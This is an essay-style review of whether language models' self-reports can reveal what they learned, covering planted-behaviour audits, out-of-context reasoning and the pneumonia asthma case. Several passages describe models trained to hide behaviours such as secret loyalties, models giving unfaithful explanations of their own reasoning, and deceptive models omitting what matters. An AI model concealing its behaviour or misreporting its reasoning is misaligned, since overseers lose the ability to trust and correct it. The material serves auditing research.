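# Self-report of learned knowledge as a test of interpretability

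## What a model learns and what it can say about it

Interpretability is the study of what a trained machine-learning model has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Most of its methods apply a separate tool to the finished model. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, allow a more direct approach because a person can ask the model and read its reply. A self-report is a model's statement about what it learned, how it behaves or how it reached an answer. In one proposed test of interpretability, a model passes if its self-reports can accurately describe the patterns it learned from its data, in words a person can use.

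Whether passing means anything depends on what training does to a model, and on how anyone could check the statement that comes out.

### From examples to weights

A language model is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as layers of connected processing units (neurons) in which each connection has a numerical strength (its weight). Text enters as numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights and passes the result on, and the last layer yields a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights during training. For each training example, it compares the network's prediction with the word that actually followed and shifts the weights slightly in whichever direction would have made that word more probable.

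Let θ be the model's weights and D a dataset of prompts x with their correct continuations y. Training looks for the θ that maximizes the sum of log p(y | x; θ) over all pairs in D. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this sum scores each example separately. It has no term that links a model's behaviour on one prompt to its description of that behaviour on another. Accurate self-description, where it occurs, is therefore a by-product unless developers train for it.

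Developers usually train a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns general information from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In fine-tuning, developers train the existing model further on a smaller, specific dataset, such as a collection of radiological images.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this kind of learning. It fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on distances between real cities and places with invented labels such as "City 50337". One training example gives the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 km. Alone, that only puts the city somewhere on a very large circle around Sydney. The distance to a second city narrows the location to at most two points, and a third distance usually decides between them. The model saw about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. The researchers added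 noise to the distances so that the model could not match figures memorised in pre-training, and they used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away so that no near neighbour would give the answer away. Together, the examples imply that City 50337 is Paris, but none of them states it. A fact or rule implied in this way is called a hidden pattern.

After fine-tuning, the model predicts distances from City 50337 fairly well. It has acquired learned knowledge, meaning a regularity in the training data that now shapes its outputs. But its weights file contains no line that reads "City 50337 = Paris". According to *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), neural networks store relationships between variables "in non-obvious ways". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the strategies Claude learns "arrive inscrutable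 to us", its developers. Part of the difficulty is that one component of a network may encode a certain concept in one context and something completely different in another (Li, *Introspective Interpretability*, 2024).

Training a model to predict distances to "City 50337", a label for Paris, rewards only accurate distances, and more than one internal arrangement could produce them. The model may have linked the label to everything it already knew about Paris, including the language and the food, or it may have fitted a set of numbers that gives roughly the right distances and connects to nothing else. Its distance predictions would look much the same either way. A better test is to ask a different kind of question, such as which country City 50337 is in, with none of the training examples in the prompt. Answering such questions correctly is called out-of-context reasoning, and the fine-tuned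 models often succeeded, but far from always.

### Adapters and activations

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model, which takes a lot of computing resources when there are hundreds of billions of them. Much of the research on self-report uses a less demanding method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights, called the adapter. To a d × k weight matrix W₀, LoRA adds the product of a d × r matrix B and an r × k matrix A, where r is small. For an input x, the layer then computes W₀x + BAx. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

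The saving comes from choosing a small r. A matrix with 12,288 rows and as many columns has about 151 million entries; with r = 2, A and B together have about 49,000. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Adapters are also convenient for experiments on self-report because they contain everything the model newly learned, and removing the adapter restores the old model. The new knowledge is no easier to read, however, since A and B are still tables of numbers.

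Weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, so they differ with every prompt. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. Adding a concept's direction to the activations strengthens the concept in the model's output, and subtracting it weakens the concept. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) rightly calls this a widely believed hypothesis about how language models work. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to push outputs towards one concept.

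In one example of such an intervention, Anthropic had Claude complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, its activations already represented the word "rabbit", which it then used to end the line. When Anthropic subtracted that part of the activations, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Experiments like this are useful for judging self-reports because they change what happens inside the model without changing the question, so researchers can see whether the answer changes too.

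### Four things a model might report

The reply "City 50337 is Paris" reports a pattern in the training data. It is about the world the data describes, and anyone with an atlas can check it.

A model can also describe its own habits. Kutsyk and Zieliński fine-tuned a model on trivia questions with confidently wrong answers, such as Paris being the capital of Latvia. They hoped the model would report the general habit of giving false or absurd answers to direct questions. Here, a description of the habit is close to a description of the training data, but the two can differ. Fine-tuning on narrow material such as insecure computer code sometimes leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. An auditor would very much want to know about that behaviour, and a paraphrase of the training data would not reveal it.

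A model can also be asked what caused a particular decision. Li imagines a user asking a medical model why it diagnosed acid reflux. If the model tends to adopt whatever diagnosis the user has suggested, even when the clinical evidence supports a different one, a true explanation would have to mention the user's suggestion. A list of symptoms consistent with acid reflux would be medically sound but would misdescribe how the model reached its diagnosis.

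Finally, a model might report its momentary internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) injected the activation pattern for a concept into a model and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), when the pattern was for text in capital letters, the model described an intense, high-volume concept in at least some trials.

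The proposed test of interpretability mainly concerns patterns in data and habits of behaviour, because those are what training stores in the weights. Explanations of single decisions are secondary, but they matter because learned regularities can be observed only through decisions, and a model that misdescribes why it chose one answer deserves less trust when it describes its general tendencies. Reports of momentary states reveal almost nothing about learned knowledge, but researchers studying them have developed careful controls against guessing that would be useful in this test.

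Other authors sort self-reports by the part of the model they describe. Li separates descriptions of a model's outputs, which anyone can compare with the outputs themselves, from descriptions of its features, circuits or parameters, which require special tools to check. Pres and colleagues add descriptions of how fine-tuning changed the weights. For the question here, it is more useful to sort self-reports by what a person would learn from them.

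### Planted behaviours

A faithful report matches what drives the model's outputs, rather than only sounding plausible. A hallucinated report is a confident self-report of something the model did not learn or does not do. To tell them apart, researchers need to know the right answer, and for an ordinary model nobody does. They therefore usually plant a behaviour, which means deliberately training it into a model, so that they know the correct self-report in advance.

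In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built and released 56 such models for testing auditing methods, all versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, which they trained in with adapters. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described evaluations of a fictional model and reported that it behaved this way. To confirm that the training had worked, the researchers ran each model through 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, had another language model score the responses, and compared the results with those of the original Llama. All 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the original.

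To report its behaviour, a model trained on documents may only need to repeat a description it has read, whereas a model trained on demonstrations has to compose its own. As one would expect, the document-trained models confessed more readily. Many models confessed so easily that Sheshadri and colleagues gave all of them extra training against disclosure, to imitate a system that conceals something. When a model with this extra training doesn't report a behaviour, it may lack a description of it or may have learned to withhold one.

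Planting also lets a researcher choose facts that no one could guess. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose products on behalf of 100 invented characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines on five attributes, including noise and price. The researchers drew the importance of each attribute at random and included only his choices in the training examples. They then compared the importances they had planted, those they inferred from the trained model's choices, and those the model reported when asked. Agreement between the planted and inferred importances shows that the model learned the task. Faithfulness is the agreement between the inferred and reported importances.

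A faithful report describes what the model does, even where that differs from what its trainers intended. If the distances a model gives for City 50337 fitted Brussels better than Paris, the reply "Paris" would misdescribe the model, even though it correctly names the city in the training data.

Kutsyk and Zieliński planted nothing in one of their eight models. Such a control is useful because it exposes any method that produces a confession whatever model it examines. Tests with planted behaviours cannot show how far their results apply to knowledge that a model picks up in ordinary training. Planted behaviours are mostly simple and come from datasets built to teach one thing, whereas real training data is mixed and full of irrelevant material. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their hidden cities.

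### Why fluent talk proves nothing by itself

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of explanations. A model can therefore produce a plausible explanation of almost anything, including itself, whether or not the explanation is true.

Addition is the clearest example. Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel computations, one that approximates the sum and one that works out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately, without such guidance.

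Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, measured the gap on a larger scale. Before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, he added a sentence saying that a domain expert had settled on a particular wrong option. In three small open models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. He then asked for explanations. In three of the four models he tested, at most 1.8 per cent of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert, and in the fourth 6.4 per cent did. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact rates may not transfer. Eftekharizadeh also cautions that an explanation that doesn't mention the expert's opinion might still draw on it, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether it does.

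A model's self-critical explanation is no more trustworthy than a self-justifying one, even if it sounds more candid. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined how six leading models misjudged the ages of authors, and how they explained the error once they were told of it. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions, though this word count is a crude measure. The bias also influenced DeepSeek V4's judgments more than those of any other model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a 1977 finding by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that people, too, often make up explanations of their own behaviour.

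A self-report can be true and still provide little information. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the standard design for such networks) because its developers trained it to give that reply. The model need not have inspected its own structure. Atkinson and colleagues call the missing property grounding, which means that the report arises from the process it describes. A related idea is privileged access, a model's advantage in describing itself over an outside observer with equal resources. Experiments have so far given mixed results on whether models have this advantage.

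The hidden city raises the same difficulty. Paris is a natural guess for any unnamed city, so a model that answered "Paris" to every such question would be right about City 50337. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original does not help much, because the original often refuses to answer, which makes it easy to beat. For most of their questions, Treutlein and colleagues therefore used a stricter baseline, which was how often the fine-tuned model gave the same answer when asked about the other hidden items, for which that answer was wrong.

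## The proposed criterion and how it differs from post-hoc explanation

Controls against lucky guesses, like those for the hidden cities, require a fixed definition of passing. Let k be a piece of knowledge that a model learned from a dataset D. The model passes for k if, when someone asks it a question that includes none of D, it states k correctly and in words the person can use. Interpretability in this sense comes in degrees, since a model may pass for one hidden city and fail for another. An overall verdict depends on which regularities the person cares about.

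"True" is ambiguous, because a statement can be true of the model, its training data or the world. If a model is fine-tuned on false trivia, the statement "Paris is the capital of Latvia" matches its training data but is false about the world. A better report would be "my training examples gave wrong answers to trivia questions". The criterion concerns what a model learned, so it requires truth about the model and its data. Whether the learned pattern also holds in the world is a separate question, even in medicine, where lives can depend on the answer.

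The usual alternative to self-report is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a finished model that a separate method produces from outside.

### Where the criterion comes from

The closest precedent is a set of three criteria for machine learning that the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie proposed in 1988. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) restate them in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express its hypotheses in symbolic form, for example as logical rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach a hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the training data.

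Neural networks easily meet the weak criterion but fail the strong one, because their weights are not a symbolic hypothesis. Michie's ordering suggests that a program must express what it has learned in symbolic form before it can teach it. A language model might skip that step and use plain sentences to teach knowledge that its weights store in unreadable form.

The ultra-strong criterion is demanding because it compares a person who has the explanation with one who has only the data. Anyone with a map could locate City 50337 from three of its distances, so the report "City 50337 is Paris" might save that person an hour without improving the answer. Better human performance also shows only that an explanation is useful, not that the system uses the method it describes, and researchers who later tried the criterion on human participants inherited this gap. Michie's field was expert systems,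 programs that apply a stored list of rules. When a user queries such a system's action, Michie wrote, the system displays the sequence of rules that produced it, "somewhat trivially but quite effectively". That display is faithful because it shows the rules the system applied. A language model, however, generates its explanation in a new computation. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would improve a pupil's sums, even though Claude adds by another method.

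In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. He separated two questions, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?". Answering the first provides transparency, which he considered at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can step through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Mathematicians may also understand the training algorithm well enough to prove, for example, that it converges to a unique solution.

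Lipton uses the term "post-hoc explanations" for answers to the question "what else can the model tell me?" They include pictures, similar cases and explanations in words, and their purpose is often to inform. He draws an analogy to a doctoral student who asks her advisor where to submit a paper. The name of a conference alone is of little use to her, because she cannot combine it with what she already knows. The forum post *operationalizing interpretability* borrows some of its questions from Lipton and comes close to the criterion when it asks what a model has learned about the process that generated its data.

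Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. The version they later published also covers relationships the model has learned. The addition matters because a model can learn things that its data only appear to support, and an auditor wants to know about those too. The formats they allow for this knowledge include natural language, pictures and equations.

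Murdoch and colleagues judge an interpretation by three standards. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model learned. Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem; a patient, a doctor and a statistician may want different but consistent accounts of the same model. The data can also misrepresent the population of interest, and they warn that such biases carry over into the model and limit what anyone can conclude from it. Self-report can improve descriptive accuracy and relevancy, but it can't correct a model that fits its data badly or data that misrepresent the population.

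### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Language models have revived Michie's idea of the machine as teacher. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) call a method agentic if the model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it. The model does this over several turns of conversation, using its estimate of what the person knows. Afterward, the person should be better able to predict the model. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which people examine the model's internals without its active participation.

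The proposed criterion judges a model's self-report by how well it helps a person predict the model's behaviour. For example, a person discusses refusals with the model, then sees new requests and guesses whether the model would refuse each one. The share of correct guesses measures what the person learned from the conversation.

Kim and colleagues also answer several objections. A conversation leaves no fixed artefact for other people to examine, so they would have the model write a summary at the end. Models often cannot explain their own behaviour, much as native speakers produce correct sentences without being able to state the grammar. Kim and colleagues hope that a person's questions will help both the person and the model work out the reasons, though they offer no experiment to show this. They concede that a deceptive model may leave out exactly what matters, and they recommend inspective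 methods for high-stakes safety work. They see some promise in questioning a model while researchers alter its activations, because a deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with evidence it does not control.

Li published a stricter proposal in February 2026 (the 2024 in its heading is a slip). In her definition, a model is introspective if its explanations of itself meet three conditions:

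- **Self-consistency.** The explanations accurately describe the model's behaviour or its internal mechanisms.
- **Causality.** A change in one brings a change in the other. If developers train a medical model to stop deferring to users' suggested diagnoses, its description of itself should change to match. Training it to state that it ignores such suggestions should, in turn, make it ignore them.
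- **Privileged access.** The outside observer that the model has to beat is a second model with equal resources, which can also see the first one's inputs and outputs. This excludes a model that merely runs itself on test questions and generalizes from the answers, since an outsider could do the same.

Li argues that introspective methods beat outside ones of the same scale. This follows from her definition, which excludes any model that cannot beat an outsider. How many kinds of explanation a model can give that meet this definition is still unknown. Li expects the advantage to be widespread but admits that this needs testing. The causality condition may also be too strong. The researcher Sam Marks pointed out to her that training might damage whatever mechanism a model uses to describe itself, so that its behaviour would change but its description would not. Li accepts this and keeps causality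 as a desirable property, but does not require it to hold after every kind of training.

A model can meet the criterion of making true and useful statements without meeting Li's definition. For example, it might correctly report a hidden pattern that an outside model could have found just as easily. That report is good enough for a person who wanted the pattern. Privileged access and causality matter more to someone who has to rely on reports that nobody can check, because both are evidence that the reports depend on what the model learned.

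### Self-report beside other methods

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Some versions calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input, and others remove or alter inputs and record the effect. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) explains that these methods can also disturb a model's internal representations or its training data. The result usually concerns one prediction. Lipton cautions that a map of the influential pixels in an image may look very different after a single pixel moves.

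Partial dependence gives a broader view. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, defines it for a model f and a feature d as

PDP(x_d) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(x_d, xᵢ₍₋d₎).

The analyst sets feature d to the same value in N real records, leaves everything else unchanged and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other values shows how the feature affects the output on average. The method needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

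A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original, either on all inputs or only near one input. We can measure how closely the two agree, but Weld and Bansal observe in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) that a surrogate necessarily works differently from the system it explains, so a user cannot be sure that it leaves out nothing important. They also see a basic tension between keeping an explanation concise and making it accurate.

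*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) illustrates that tension. The researchers had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audit 32 models that predicted death or dependency in stroke patients. It could send the models invented patients and see the predictions, but not the weights. The surrogates it wrote matched the models' outputs with a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match, but had a median of 128 terms, far more than a person can keep in mind. An analyst's surrogate with 42 terms reached 0.959. The researchers had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, such as a subgroup whose risk the model underestimated, and GPT-6 Astra found it in 69 of 72 runs. A script written for the purpose found all 24. These models had only 25 inputs, so they were much easier to query thoroughly than a language model would be. Still, anyone who claims an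 advantage for self-report has to compare it with outside auditors this capable.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The researcher must think of the property first. A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the model uses it.

Trained activation readers are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Like a self-reporting model, they answer in sentences, but what they recover depends heavily on how the other model acquired its behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models trained directly on a behaviour with models that learned it by imitating an already trained one. Both groups showed the behaviour equally often, but the models that learned by imitation were on average 2.5 times less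 interpretable to these readers. A reader's failure to report a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

| Method | Who produces the account | What it is about | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | An algorithm, whose scores a person interprets | Usually one prediction | Direct calculation on the model, often valid only near one input |
| Surrogate model | A simpler model, which a person reads | One prediction or the whole model | Measured agreement with the original's outputs |
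| Probe | A small classifier | One property that the researcher chose | Accuracy on new activations, which does not show use |
| Trained activation reader | A second language model | Whatever the activations on a given prompt represent | Trials on models with known behaviours |
| Self-report | The model itself | One prediction, a habit or a pattern across the dataset | Nothing built in; trials with planted behaviours |

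A method can fall between an activation reader and a self-reporting model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li and colleagues keep the model under study fixed and train a copy to explain it. They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training alters the copy.

The methods give very different results for the hidden city. Feature attribution on one distance question would presumably highlight the words "City 50337" and "Sydney". A surrogate fitted to the predicted distances could recover a latitude and longitude if the analyst guessed that the numbers described places on a globe. A probe could find the latitude if a researcher thought to look for it. The self-report "it is Paris" requires no such guess about the form of the answer, and it refers to a place the reader already knows, but it comes with no supporting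 evidence.

### The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records

A case from medicine separates what a method can show about a model from what anyone can learn about patients. In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

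A less accurate program, which learned explicit rules, produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent home people who badly needed hospital care.

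The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression. They knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from a network, such as retraining it without the asthma feature. But they worried because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind it had learned.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more readable type of model to the records of 14,199 patients, with 46 features for each. It adds up a separate curve for every feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

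log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A doctor can see that the asthma term lowers the predicted risk and set it to zero. The model was also slightly more accurate on these records than the other methods tested, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846 for random forests, a standard black-box method. Its curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, probably again because such patients received earlier or more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana says he believes the neural network of the 1990s had also learned about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning program had not learned those patterns, so none of its rules contained them. This is a serious weakness of judging an opaque model by a readable one trained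 on the same data, and a good reason to want the opaque model itself to report what it has learned.

If the old network were still available, feature attribution for an asthmatic patient would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, provided someone chose such a patient and looked. Partial dependence would show the same on average, since predictions would be lower with asthma set to "yes" in every record than with it set to "no". A surrogate would show the pattern if it kept an asthma term, which a very simple surrogate might drop. A probe would confirm that the activations contain information about asthma, as expected for an input, but not whether asthma raises or lowers the predicted risk.

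The network had no language, so it could not report anything. But a language model fine-tuned on the same records, written out as sentences, could in principle answer an open question such as "which patients had a surprisingly low risk?". A trained activation reader could also answer it, if the activations on some prompt represented the pattern. The main advantage of asking in words is that nobody would have to suspect asthma beforehand.

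The wording of the answer matters. "In these records, patients with asthma died less often" is faithful and true, but "Asthma protects people with pneumonia" is false and dangerous, even though it leads to the same predictions. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting even their readable model causally, because adding or removing correlated features would change its curves.

No method could have recovered the reason for the pattern from the records, because none of the 46 features describes the treatment a patient received. Suppose, for illustration, that 7 per cent of asthmatic patients died and that 95 per cent of them had intensive care. The care may have made no difference, with 7 per cent dying either way. Or perhaps 5 per cent of those who had intensive care died, compared with 45 per cent of those who did not, since 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.07. Records that list asthma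 and deaths but not care would be the same in both cases, as would any model trained on them and any fully accurate account of that model.

Weld and Bansal suggest adding a feature for whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist. A model retrained with this feature would probably show asthma raising the risk. That would help only if enough asthmatic patients had gone without such care. If almost all had received it, the estimate for those who had not would depend on a few deaths.

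A language model might offer the explanation anyway, by mentioning that hospitals treat asthmatic patients aggressively. It would have learned this from medical writing in pre-training, and the hospital would still have to check it. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) used GPT-4 in a similar role. GPT-4 received the graphs of a readable pneumonia model, described the whole model in words and looked for surprising shapes, for instance in the curve for creatinine, a marker of kidney function. This is a sensible division of labour, but GPT-4's comments were not self-reports, because it was describing another model and had medical knowledge of its own.

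Surprising patterns in a model are often noise. In Liu and Yang's audit, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight models without planted flaws. Only 11 per cent of them held in patients who joined the stroke trial later, compared with 6 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of features. The test required a statistically clear effect, so some weak but genuine relationships will have failed it. GPT-6 Astra had described the models closely, but most of the unexpected relationships it found were not a reliable guide to future patients, and they would have been no more reliable if the models had reported them themselves.

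### Objections

A short decision tree seems to refute the criterion. Kovalerchuk and colleagues give a typical branch, in which a case belongs to class 1 if x₁ is above 5, x₂ is below 7 and x₃ is above 10. Anyone can apply this rule by hand. The tree is about as transparent as a model can be, but it fails the criterion because it cannot report what it has learned.

A person or a program prints the tree, so calling the printout a self-report stretches the term, even though a defender can cite Michie's expert systems as a precedent. It is better to concede that a model can be transparent without passing the test, and to ask how useful that transparency is. A domain expert may understand every condition in the branch without knowing why it works, which is why Kovalerchuk and colleagues distinguish an explainable model from one that someone has explained. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and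 Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) likewise treats the ease of computing a model as independent of its scientific content. Larger trees are also harder to read. Hardly anyone could make sense of a branch with 50 conditions, and Lipton notes that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

The opposite case is a model that produces fluent explanations but remains opaque. *Pando* (2026) shows how easily developers could build one. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by following decision trees that they had chosen. They trained some versions to give only the decision, others to add a short reason that was faithful to the tree, and others to add an unfaithful one. They kept only models that were more than 95 per cent accurate, so a model could follow its tree almost perfectly while giving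 reasons that had nothing to do with it. A reader who saw a single answer could not have told whether the reason was faithful. Even the faithful versions were no more transparent in Lipton's sense, because their weights were as unreadable as before.

The criterion is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for transparency. This is not a decisive objection, because people want more from interpretability than transparency. Someone who wants to know what a hundred thousand patient records have in common does not need to follow the model's computation. But ruling out a hidden behaviour requires more than the model's self-report, as both supporters and critics of self-report agree. Li thinks introspection is unlikely ever to provide a complete account of a model's mechanisms, and wants mechanistic tools to supply the training targets for self-reports and to check them.

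Lipton's scheme raises a different difficulty, because it counts explanations in words as post-hoc. Murdoch and colleagues would presumably agree, since they call any method that extracts information from a trained model post-hoc. Under their definition, self-report is itself a post-hoc method, so it can't be contrasted with post-hoc explanation.

Self-report is post-hoc explanation, but that label covers two different arrangements. In Lipton's main example of verbal explanation, one model chooses actions in a game and another learns to imitate explanations given by human players. Nothing in that training makes the explanations depend on the reasons for the first model's actions. When a model describes itself, the same weights produce the behaviour and the description, so such a dependence is possible, though not guaranteed, as Claude's inaccurate account of how it does addition shows. The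 important distinction is whether the report would change if the learned knowledge changed, and experiments can settle that. Lipton says his division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not absolute. He requires post-hoc work to have a clear objective and evidence that the explanation meets it, and a planted pattern provides both.

The word "useful" may be the weakest part of the criterion, because usefulness can conflict with truth. Lipton warns that developers who optimize explanations to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones. Weld and Bansal cite psychological research finding that people preferred simple explanations to more probable ones, and that merely explaining a claim made people more inclined to believe it. Scoring reports by how helpful readers found them would reward those weaknesses. Having readers predict the model's behaviour afterwards, as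 Kim and colleagues propose, avoids most of the problem.

Two papers suggest other ways to define usefulness. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) argues that an interesting finding must be both interpretable and unexpected. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes that interpretability work should lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. Neither standard depends on who produces the explanation, and a false report could meet both, so they can only supplement a test of truth. The asthma rule was true of the records and met both standards, because it surprised the doctors and led to a decision not to use a network with unknown faults on their patients.

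## Stating a pattern learned from scattered examples

GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on examples that gave only distances and compass directions for City 50337, yet it could often name the city when asked. This is an instance of out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, applies the term more broadly, to any conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when none of it appears in the prompt or in the model's written reasoning.

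Evans's simplest example is a question about who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If a model has to answer immediately and replies "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably combined two stored facts while processing the question. To identify the hidden city, the model has to combine thousands of examples, and Evans suggests that part of the reasoning happens during training.

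Berglund and colleagues first defined out-of-context reasoning in 2023. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that always answers in German. When they then prompted a model as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. These models produced a behaviour after training on a description of it, whereas self-report of learned knowledge requires a model to produce the description after seeing only examples.

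### The set-up

*Connecting the Dots* makes this precise. Let z be the hidden value, for instance the identity of City 50337. One function of z produces the training documents and another produces the test questions:

D = {d₁, …, dₙ} ~ φ_T(z) and Q ~ φ_E(z).

The researchers fine-tune a model on D and then ask it the questions in Q, with nothing from D in the prompt. The questions differ in form from the training documents, and answering them requires skills or facts from pre-training. D and Q have little in common besides z and the invented label, so a model that does well on Q has probably extracted z from D.

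Some questions ask for z directly ("which city is this?"). Treutlein and colleagues call these reflection questions, and the answers are self-reports in the sense used here. Other questions require the model to use z without stating it, for example by naming a common food in City 50337.

The researchers were concerned that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data and still leave enough clues for a model to infer it. The same ability to infer would let a model pass the proposed test of interpretability.

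A commenter in the online discussion of *Connecting the Dots* gave a simple account of how a model can describe something when its fine-tuning rewarded only predictions. On this account, GPT-3.5 learned in pre-training to represent a function such as x − 176, write it down, apply it and answer questions about it. It lacks only a link between the invented name and that existing concept. Each fine-tuning step strengthens this link slightly, because the link improves predictions. Later work on the internal mechanism has found something similar in several cases.

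### Five kinds of hidden value

| Task | Example of a hidden value | What a typical training document contains | Training documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | City 50337 is Paris | The distance or direction between a hidden city and a known one | 25,225 |
| Coins | A coin lands heads with probability 0.7 | The result of one flip | 6,000 |
| Functions | f(x) = ⌊x/3⌋ | The output for one input | 96,000 |
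| Mixture of functions | Either x − 1 or 3x, at random | Three inputs with their outputs | 6,000 |
| Parity | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | Whether a sum of variables is odd or even | 32,000 |

For the cities, the researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with different code numbers for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. When predicting distances to new reference cities at least 2,000 km away, the models were off by 283 km on average. When asked which city a code number stood for, they gave the right name 56 per cent of the time. On a five-option question about local food, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent, even though the wrong dishes came from nearby countries.

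Every training example and question came with instructions stating that the code numbers stood for real cities, so the models had to infer which city each number stood for, but not that it stood for a city. An auditor looking for an unsuspected pattern, like the one for asthma, cannot give that hint.

The functions task had many more possible answers. The researchers gave 19 simple functions random six-letter names and trained GPT-3.5 to predict their outputs for whole numbers between −99 and 98. Half of the 96,000 training examples were of this kind, about 13 for each combination of function and input. The rest used eight of the functions in sums and compositions. They then asked the model for a Python definition of a function and ran the code to check it.

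The models defined most of the simple functions correctly at least some of the time. They could also invert functions, producing an input for a given output, although training had always shown the input first. In a further experiment with constants of up to about a thousand, the models still did well on functions such as x + 883, which are unlikely to appear often in pre-training data. This suggests that they did not succeed only because functions like x + 14 are common in that data.

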